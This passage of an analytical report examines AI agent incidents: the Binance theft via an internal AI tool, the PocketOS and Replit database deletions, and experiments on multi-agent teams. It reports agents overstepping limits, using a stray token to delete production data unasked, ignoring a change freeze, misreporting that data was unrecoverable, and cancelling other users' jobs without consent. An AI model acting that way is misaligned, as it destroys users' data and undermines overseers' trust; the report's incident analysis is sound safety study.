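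A buyer also needs to know what share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with its defences on, because a vendor could reach an attack success rate of zero with an agent that does hardly anything. Suppose the invoice agent handles 190 out of 200 genuine invoices when it can write to anyone, and 165 when it can write only to approved addresses. The restriction lowers the completion rate by 12.5 percentage points and leaves the bookkeeper 25 more invoices to handle by hand, which takes two and a half hours at six minutes each. In return, no letter can make the agent email documents to a stranger, however clever the wording. Many firms would accept that trade for an agent that can read their contracts, but some would refuse it for one that only sorts newsletters.

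### The theft from Binance

Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November 2026, five days after it happened. The attackers had been preparing since June.

In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team, which looks after the systems that store and transfer cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious search advertisement. The engineer then downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a popular program for installing other software. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer worked with.

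In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, through a genuine recruitment site. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the engineer had several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist. The interviewers then asked the engineer to take a coding test, which the engineer downloaded to a work computer. The test contained malicious code that replaced part of a real development tool and let the attackers send commands to the computer.

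On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the computers of two engineers who worked on the wallets. One was the engineer from June. On that engineer's new computer they found an access token that let its holder deploy containers (packages of software that run on a company's servers).

On 29 October they logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen token to deploy a container and ran a script against the service that signs wallet transactions. A signature makes a cryptocurrency transfer valid. In four minutes, 233.46 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets. Bitcoin and other currencies followed.

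Binance began suspending withdrawals after an internal alert about the large transfers, but some transfers still went through. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report, the company had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. About $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, was frozen by early November. Binance promised to repay its customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

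This entire account comes from Binance, which published it within a week and has a strong interest in describing its attackers as sophisticated. The fake interviews and the tampered Homebrew are easy to believe because they fit a pattern that security researchers had warned about for years. Outside auditors have not yet confirmed the rest.

### Ori Segal's argument

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued that the only new element of the attack was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he listed the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. In his view, most cybersecurity experts have been asking since 2023 what hackers can do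 with AI models, but few have asked how hackers could use a company's own AI tools.

Other experts put more weight on the attackers' own use of AI. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive targets. Segal is right that the method didn't require a chatbot, since fake recruiters were fooling engineers before chatbots existed, but a chatbot can help them write more convincing messages.

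A third explanation is the engineers' enthusiasm for AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, points out that the engineer who downloaded the tampered Homebrew was trying to install an AI coding tool. The headline goes too far, because people install Homebrew for many reasons and Binance detected that infection. The infection helped the attackers choose their targets, but they later broke in through someone else's computer.

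Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he gains from publicity about fake interviews, but his advice doesn't favor his product. He thinks nobody can offer a reliable way to recognise a fake employer, and he recommends running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards.

### Agent risk or ordinary access control

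Segal's claim is about novelty, and a new element in an attack is not necessarily what caused the loss. One way to judge the AI tool's importance is to ask which precaution might have stopped the attackers at each stage.

| Stage | What the attackers gained | A precaution that might have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| June: tampered Homebrew | Knowledge of who worked on the wallets | Installing software only from an approved source |
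| September: fake coding test | Control of one engineer's computer | Running outside code on a disposable virtual machine |
| 20 October: internal AI tool | Control of two wallet engineers' computers | Limiting what the tool could reach on one employee's behalf |
| 29 October: stolen token | Their own software next to the wallets | A short-lived token, or a second person's approval for each deployment |
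| 29 October: signed transfers | About $6.3 billion | A cap on transfers and a rehearsed way to revoke permissions |

Four of the five precautions have nothing to do with AI, and the one for the AI tool is mostly access control. Assigning the tool a percentage of the loss doesn't make sense, because each stage of the attack led to the next and the attackers needed nearly all of them. But some stages would have been easier to replace than others. With control of one engineer's computer and weeks to spare, the attackers might have reached the wallet engineers some other way, for example with a message from a trusted colleague's account. Without the token or something equally powerful, control of the engineers' computers would have been much less useful.

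How far the AI tool was an agent risk depends on how the attackers used it, which is unclear from Muncaster's detailed summary of Binance's report. One possibility is that the tool could carry out tasks on other employees' computers, and the attackers asked it to, posing as the engineer whose computer they controlled. That would be an agent risk, but it would differ from EchoLeak because the request would have come through a real employee's account instead of being hidden in an outsider's text. A defence that separates trusted from untrusted text would have treated the request as trusted.

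The attackers may instead have found a weakness in the tool's software and used it to spread their own code. In that case, any program installed on many computers, such as one that distributes updates, could have served the same purpose, and it would have been a coincidence that this one contained a model.

Binance later rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation. Either way, the tool connected an engineer outside the wallet team to computers that could reach the wallets. AI tools are more likely than most software to have such connections because they become more useful with every system they can reach, and employees who want to save time will press for more access.

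Binance seems to have felt some of this pressure. Its co-chief executive, Yi He, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). Binance will now limit employees to the information they need for their jobs and invite three outside security companies to audit it. This doesn't establish that the loosened permissions included the stolen token or the AI tool's access. If they did, AI contributed to the theft mainly through people's decisions about access, and the model itself may have mattered very little.

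On the public evidence, most of the loss came from ordinary access control failures, which would have been just as dangerous at an exchange without AI. The AI tool probably made the attack quicker and may have made it harder to notice.

### Who could have acted

Only Microsoft could repair the EchoLeak flaw. The architecture firm could have reduced the possible damage by tightening its file permissions, or avoided it by not buying Copilot, but it couldn't change how Copilot combined a stranger's email with confidential files. Aim Labs could only find and report the flaw. The firm's best protection was a vendor that took the report seriously. Before buying a similar product, the firm could reasonably ask how many such reports the vendor had received and how long the repairs took.

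Binance ran the tool and controlled nearly every useful precaution. It decided what the tool could reach, how long tokens lasted and what engineers could run on their work computers. If Binance had built the tool on another company's model, the model maker would have seen at most some requests from a paying customer's account, with little to indicate that a thief had written them.

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers, deployers, users and others share responsibility for agent security, and other industry frameworks likewise divide responsibility for prompt injection among several parties. The Forum's members build models and sell agents, so they benefit from the view that customers are partly responsible. The Binance case supports that view fairly well, but EchoLeak supports it much less because the customers' share of responsibility was so small.

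The standards that apply also differ. The Forum counts ISO/IEC 27001 and the US government's cybersecurity guidance among the older rules that remain relevant to the systems an agent runs on. Security auditors are familiar with tokens, software installation and staff permissions, so an audit under those rules could have found most of what went wrong at Binance. EchoLeak would be harder to find this way. An auditor could have confirmed that Copilot respected every employee's file permissions, which it did, since the architect was entitled to see the fee. The failure was that an outsider's text could direct what happened to the fee afterwards, and an auditor would find that only by asking about prompt injection.

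Strict precautions at a company like Binance also have drawbacks. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that the laptops developers use are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of the developers' work. An engineer who needs a colleague's approval for every installation and deployment will get less done, and may look for a way around the rules.

Segal advises employers to take an inexpensive step and announce in advance that they won't punish anyone who reports running a fake employer's test on a work computer. Without that assurance, an engineer may keep quiet because reporting the test means admitting to a job search. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance. But more than a month passed between the interviews in September and the theft on 29 October, and an early report could have given any company in that position time to replace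 the computer.

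## The PocketOS database deletion: four companies and one mistaken action

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was working on a routine task in a test system when it ran into a problem, and it tried to solve the problem by deleting something nobody had asked it to delete. No attacker or planted text was involved.

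Four companies were involved in the deletion. Anthropic made the language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor built the coding agent around it. Railway, a cloud provider, stored the database. PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway.

### From Friday afternoon to Monday

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, and found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage unit where Railway keeps a database's files.

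The agent needed an access token to delete the volume, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services. The agent used it to send Railway a one-line deletion request. The volume, which held the production database PocketOS's customers were using, was deleted in nine seconds.

- **Friday 24 April.** Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".
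- **Saturday 25 April.** People arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.
- **Monday 27 April.** Crane announced that Cooper had told him the data were back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

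The database was restored from an old backup, so rental firms that had signed up in the previous three months no longer had accounts in it. The payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Sources give different dates for the deletion. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, gives 24 April. That fits Crane's remark that Railway had promoted a product on 23 April, "the day before our incident". Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is filed under 27 April, by which time the story had spread.

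The length of the outage is also uncertain. The OECD's machine-written summary and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both report 30 hours, but Crane gave that figure as the time that had passed when he wrote. His customers were working again by then, with large gaps in their records. PocketOS lacked its complete data for about three days, and Crane didn't say how long its software was completely down.

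### What the token allowed

Crane's main complaint about Railway was that its customers could not restrict tokens. He wrote that every token was "effectively root", meaning it gave complete control. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed and that the token involved had account-wide access, the widest available.

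A token's scope is the set of things it lets software reach and do. Railway has four kinds:

| Kind of token | What it reaches | Could it delete a production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | Yes |
| Workspace | One team's projects | Yes, if the volume is in that workspace |
| Project | One environment in one project, such as staging | Yes, if it was issued for production |
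| OAuth (a user logs in and grants an outside program access) | What the user agreed to share | Only with administrator rights |

Railway customers could restrict a token to one environment, although Crane claimed they couldn't. Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens with this limit in January 2026. If the agent had used a project token for staging, Railway would have refused its request.

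But he was largely right that customers couldn't restrict a token to certain actions. In September 2026 a customer, 0xsikipon, reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that a project token can create, change and delete volumes. Custom domains usually belong to a live service. If PocketOS's did, the narrowest ordinary token for managing them would have been a project token for production, which could probably have deleted the database too. Railway's statement that "the right scope existed" therefore seems to overstate the protection its project tokens offered for this job.

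PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains. Some other cloud providers offer something close to this. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* lists permissions that each cover one type of resource and one action, such as viewing account details. Railway's customers had asked for similar limits before the deletion. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, one customer wanted a read-only token for "peace of mind" when using Railway's command-line program with AI agents.

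It was also easy to accidentally create a token with too much access. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, the user jjao explained that leaving the workspace field blank produces an account-wide token, and called this "slightly unintuitive". Most people would expect a blank field to mean no access or a default. It is unknown whether PocketOS's token was created this way, but Abdelwahab acknowledged that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the work required.

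Narrow tokens can also create risk, because each missing permission gives developers a reason to keep a powerful token in a file. The project tokens that 0xsikipon described could delete a volume but couldn't rename one, so a developer who wanted to automate renaming had to use a broader token.

### Immediate deletion and the missing backups

Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing their services, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, the interface through which programs send requests, where deletions took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explained that automated scripts rely on the API to carry out requests without requiring confirmation. This is reasonable for starting a server, but it meant that deletions made through the API had less protection than those made in the dashboard.

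Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both were deleted together. Railway had warned in its documentation by February 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Well before the incident, a customer, tlonny, wrote in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* that they often wiped test volumes and worried about wiping the live one by mistake and losing its backups too.

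According to Abdelwahab, the deletion request also marked the backups as deleted, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He added that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. He didn't say which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS.

Both accounts can be accurate, given what each side could see. PocketOS had no backup from the past three months that it could restore itself, while Railway had a copy that only its own staff could use. That copy was no help to a car rental firm on Saturday morning. Oddly, Railway had off-site copies of everything but still couldn't say after 30 hours whether recovery was possible. It may have designed those copies for the loss of a whole data centre and had little practice restoring a single customer's volume from them, but this is a guess.

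### Railway's changes

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to clarify what access each kind of token gives. A forum member, sungkhum, asked about the first change in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* and got confirmation that both deletion routes now have the same two-day grace period.

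A delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, and under the new rule he could probably have undone the deletion before most of his customers knew about it. But a database that nobody opens over the weekend could be deleted at 4 p.m. on Friday and permanently erased at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before the office opens on Monday. The delay is also a drawback for customers who are legally required to erase data promptly.

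Abdelwahab wrote that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is true of this particular request, but a database can be lost in other ways. In May 2026 muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reported accidentally replacing a database volume and was told that the grace period covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones. An agent with the database's password could also empty the tables without deleting the volume, and the delay wouldn't help. As of August 2026, Railway still told customers that volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume. For that purpose it recommended logical dumps, which are files of the database's contents that a customer can keep with another company.

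Railway's *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) announced commands for restoring a database to its state at a chosen moment, such as half an hour earlier. The restored copy goes into a separate service, so a mistaken restore doesn't overwrite anything. The commands would also help when tables have been emptied.

Railway also wants agents to use a connection service it built for them, instead of raw requests and tokens left in files. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concluded that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue" this way. That claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools rules out some actions but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. The PocketOS agent also never used this service. It had a command line, a single tool that can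 open any file the user can open and send a request to any address on the internet. An agent with a command line and a stray token can always bypass the service.

By November 2026, Railway's advertised setup for coding agents ended with the agent "signed in as you". This is convenient and avoids storing another token in a file. But it seems to give the agent the same access as the user, and the founder of a small company usually has access to everything.

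### A control for each company

Every one of the four companies could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

| Company | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop and ask before an irreversible step nobody requested | Prevents many such deletions, but not reliably |
| Cursor | Hold any command that changes an outside system until a person approves it | Prevents the deletion, if the person reads the request |
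| Railway | Tokens that allow only certain actions | Refuses the request |
| Railway | A 48-hour delay on every deletion | Limits the loss to a short interruption |
| PocketOS | No production tokens where an agent can read them | Leaves the agent unable to send a valid request |
| PocketOS | A daily copy of the database with another provider | Limits the loss to a day's bookings |

Anthropic's control is the least certain. A model trained to be careful with deletions can still misjudge one. In this case the agent seems to have mistaken the volume for part of the test system, so it would have judged the deletion harmless.

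Cursor instructed the agent never to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked, though the version of the instructions Crane published mentions only commands for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Crane also cites Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can block commands destructive to a production system. It isn't clear why they didn't block this one. The command was an ordinary web request containing "volumeDelete", which a filter for known dangerous commands could easily miss. Crane didn't report whether his team had set the agent to run commands without approval, which would affect how responsible Cursor was for the failure.

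He rightly concludes from this that instructions to a model are advice and that enforcement has to come from tokens and interfaces. The same reasoning applies to PocketOS, which he leaves out of his list of failures. He wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. But even a token that could only remove domains could have taken its customers' websites offline, so an unprotected file was a poor place to keep it. PocketOS's customers also can't rent out a car without its records, so it should have kept a recent copy somewhere else, whatever it believed about Railway's backups.

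PocketOS probably gave the agent access to production by accident. In Crane's account, the team gave the agent a task in staging, and it got into production with a token nobody had meant it to use. The Freedom of the Press Foundation instead attributes the loss partly to a decision by PocketOS to grant that access. The practical lesson is nearly the same in either case, because an agent can reach any system that the files on its computer give access to. A developer who wants to keep an agent in staging has to run it on a machine, or in an isolated part of one, that holds no credentials for anything outside staging.

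The most dependable controls in the table are Railway's delay and PocketOS's own copy, because they work whatever the agent's reason for the deletion, and would have worked equally well against an employee's mistake or a thief. As at Binance, an ordinary security audit could have found the weaknesses in access and backups. The approval step is more specific to agents, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no control for it.

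A chatbot using the same model could have made the same mistake by telling a PocketOS developer to delete the volume. The developer would then have had to find the token, write the request and send it. During those few minutes, a person who knew the system might have recognised the volume.

Cursor and Anthropic said nothing publicly in the first days, and Tom's Hardware noted at the time of the recovery that it had seen no statement from either. Cooper first replied that Railway had "evals for this", but Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own assistant, and they would not have affected a request from another company's agent. Crane left the question of the model maker's responsibility for a later post and wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Whether anyone owed PocketOS money would depend on its contracts, which are separate from industry models for dividing such duties.

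### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treated this reply as an admission, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing", and most news reports quoted it.

In part of its reply, the agent described what had happened: it had sent the request, nobody had asked for a deletion, and it had not looked up how volumes work. Anyone can check these points against a log of its commands, without relying on the agent's account.

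The rest of the reply is about the model's reasons, and it is weak evidence of what they were. When Crane asked his question, the model received the conversation so far, including its rules, its own command and its user's complaint, and produced text that fitted that conversation. It had no record of the calculations that had led to the deletion. A different model given the same log and asked to answer in the first person would probably have written a similar confession, even though it had deleted nothing.

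The question also encouraged the agent to blame itself. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* points out that agents run on the same "obsequious" models as consumer chatbots. Developers train these models to be agreeable, and the agreeable response to an angry customer is to accept the blame. The agent even confessed to breaking the rule about Git commands, which doesn't cover deleting a storage volume.

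The explanation may still be correct, since a mistaken belief that the volume belonged only to staging would account for the deletion. Better evidence would be a list of the files the agent had opened and anything it wrote before it sent the request, when nobody had yet objected. This wouldn't be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can mislead. An investigator could also run the same task 50 times in a sealed copy of the system, with and without a label marking the volume as production. If the deletions stopped when the label was present, that would support the mistaken belief much more strongly than any apology.

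A company that takes the confession literally will add another instruction telling the agent to check first, even though it already had one.

### Replit, a law professor and other deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and recovered the data.

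Replit supplied both the agent and the hosting, so it could fix most of the problem alone. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. PocketOS had a staging system, but its agent and storage came from two companies, and neither could see that a task in staging had led to a deletion in production.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in his teaching materials, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. The deletion didn't involve a cloud provider's API. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. Renumbering pages doesn't require permission to delete anything. An architecture firm that wanted an agent to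 renumber its drawings could give it a copy of the folder and replace the originals only after someone had looked at the result.

Newer models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), a Russian report titled *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") after the model's own message. Backups saved only part of the data. A month later the same model wiped a developer's profile directory during a routine backup because it took the directory for a temporary copy, and it apologised for a "typo" (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). Claude wrote to Baude of its own "carelessness".

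These apologies would make sense from a tired or distracted person, but it is hard to know what they mean from a model. In three of the incidents, including PocketOS, the agent seems to have mistaken something valuable for something disposable. Recovery depended mostly on whether there was a copy the agent could not reach. Baude had one in Dropbox and soon recovered everything, while the developer in Antipov's report had only a partial copy.

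### Counting such incidents

Cases like these are easy to find, but nobody has a good estimate of how common they are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for securing agents, so it benefits from a high count.

Even an honest count of 188 incidents wouldn't give a rate without the number of tasks agents carried out over the same period. If they carried out 10 million, the rate would be about one incident per 53,000 tasks; if 100 million, about one per 532,000. The true number of incidents is certainly higher than any public count, because most companies that lose data to an agent have no reason to announce it. Crane published his story partly to put pressure on Railway, and Baude wanted to warn others.

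Double counting can inflate incident totals. The AI Incident Database and the OECD both list the PocketOS deletion, but under dates three days apart, so a researcher who merged the two lists by date would count it twice. Some entries also rest on one person's post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Anthropic's coding agent "allegedly" deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The caution is appropriate because outsiders can rarely inspect the computer.

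A vendor could produce a more useful figure from its own logs, such as how many deletion requests its agents send per million tasks and how many of those deletions users later reverse. Cloud providers that delay deletions could measure reversals directly and compare how often customers undo deletions made by agents and by people. Railway now delays deletions on both routes, but to make this comparison it would need a way to tell an agent's requests from an ordinary script's.

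## Teams of agents: two experiments on shared tasks

A single agent deleted the PocketOS database, but many products now divide a job between several agents. This adds a risk that a chatbot doesn't have, because each agent can do its part acceptably while none checks the whole result. Two experiments from late 2026 compared teams of agents with one agent running the same model, and the teams usually did worse.

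### How products combine agents

Vendors and users combine agents in roughly three ways:

- A coordinator hands out the work. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes a supervisor agent that breaks down a request and assigns the parts to specialist agents. AWS now calls this product Agents Classic and has put it in maintenance mode.
- Agents work as a group and talk to each other. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a lead agent starts several teammates, which share a task list and send each other messages. The feature is experimental and off by default.
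- Separate agents serve separate people and meet over something they share, such as a calendar or a group food order. Often nobody designed this as a team.

### Nine agents build a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents with a common goal. In their main task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

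The researchers deliberately made the two goals incompatible, so the agents had to choose between staying within the budget and saving lives. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 of the 28 cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, but the budget covered treatment for only 14 people. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

A second task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. Here the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

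The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The manager split the work into eight parts, one for each programmer. The agents could not message each other directly. The researchers compared this team with a single programmer agent on five Claude models, running each set-up about 30 times.

| Model | Sepsis: team's score compared with one agent | News: team's score compared with one agent |
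|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

With Mythos Preview, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program. The same model had the smallest gap on the news task, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another.

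The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with harmless requests and others who wanted help with things such as getting around sanctions. Another model graded the proposals for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Teams running Opus 4.1 clearly scored lower than a single agent. Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.8 to 0.95 points lower when the prompts stressed business results, and the other models had smaller gaps. The small gap for Sonnet 4.6 under those prompts means little because the comparison excluded 124 of the single agent's 150 runs, including those that produced no proposal.

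A low safety score doesn't by itself show that an agent malfunctioned, since its instructions included saving money and a program that misses sepsis cases does that. The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the right one because it had access to the whole problem. That is reasonable for sepsis, but a hospital would want to decide for itself how to weigh safety against cost.

### Diffusion of responsibility

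The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility. The term comes from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Here, an agent that would have prevented a harm when working alone fails to do so in a team.

To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Sonnet had to support each "yes" with a quotation. It also recorded whether an agent had left the repair to someone else or argued that none was needed.

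Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, found problems less often and were less likely to fix the ones they found. Across all five models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. The difference fell to 3.9 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, discovery and repair, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

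On the news task, these behaviours accounted for only 16%, and even that could have been due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis result but at best a small part of the explanation for the news result. The 84% figure for the sepsis task also has weaknesses. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but could only observe the behaviours, so something else may have caused both the missing tests and the missed patients. The model that assessed the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement.

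*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, shows in more detail how a team of agents can lose track of a danger. When a manager divided a task, any constraint it left out of an agent's instructions tended to disappear. In one run, an agent proposed a recommendation method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

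### What the remedies did

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the unchanged team, with a single agent for comparison.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
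| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

The group chat's effect varied widely. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either. The researchers tried having dedicated reviewers, other programmers, or the manager approve each part before its programmer could finish it. Even reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap. Shen and colleagues had seen a possible reason when their reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and then approved the work.

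The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, appointing a lead worked much better than telling all eight that each was personally responsible, which was ineffective. But on the news task, a lead alone made almost no difference.

The manager wrote the safety specification before dividing the work and shared it with every programmer. It seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious, and it didn't lead to more testing. This may be why it combined well with the lead. The combination was the most reliable remedy, although it closed only about two thirds of the gap on the news task.

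Giving an agent a title is probably not enough on its own to improve a team's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on building a computer game in which appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference to a poor result. The safety lead had a narrower job and could test the result.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

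*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. The 77 scenarios fall into four settings. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
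| Programmers share test machines before a software release | Value of the changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients need places in a clinic's full calendar | Patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Friends order food or book a trip together | One user's particular request honoured | About twice as often as the team | – |

The other models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba (the Qwen family), also generally did better with a coordinator. The causes differed between settings.

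In one scenario, the jobs needed almost three times the overnight budget, so somebody had to drop work. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The problem with the OpenAI and Qwen agents was that they cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, which shows that a good result for the group can still be unacceptable to one of its members.

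In the clinic, agents often had information but didn't use it. Opus 5 agents failed to book some patients in time when the facts about them arrived over several calls. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient by the end. Agents often offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine one.

The main difficulty in the group orders was timing. A user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before the request had entered its working context. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as a user's need to eat early because of a medication schedule.

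Each problem needed its own remedy. A lead agent helped with the overnight budget, but restricting checkout to a lead did not improve the group orders. A software check that blocked an order while messages were unread did help. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73% met the request with the check, compared with 46% without it. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator didn't get those instructions, so this doesn't show that a team does better than a coordinator when both have them.

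The comparison also favours the coordinator by letting it see every user's request at once, which separate users may not want. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* treats privacy as one of the main difficulties for an agent that serves several people. A patient, for example, would have good reason not to share an agent with strangers.

### Simulations, models and prompts

Neither experiment involved real patients, and the researchers chose tasks in which the goals or the users conflict, so the size of the gaps can't predict how often a product on sale will fail. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, counts three recent incidents outside simulations in which several agents were important, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. These cases show that groups of agents can do serious harm, but there is no single-agent case to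 compare them with.

The gap depends heavily on the model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude. A paper by Shen and colleagues, which has four of the same authors and uses the same tasks, found that the gap nearly disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5 on the consulting and sepsis tasks but not on the news task. It found no general gap for two OpenAI models, but this is weaker evidence against a gap than it seems, because one of those models scored low on ethics even when working alone and the other couldn't follow the instructions for sending emails.

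Human raters confirmed part of the result. When Shen and colleagues asked them to judge 74 consulting proposals, they also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, so the gap isn't just an artifact of the grading model. Independent researchers have not yet repeated the sepsis experiment with other companies' current models.

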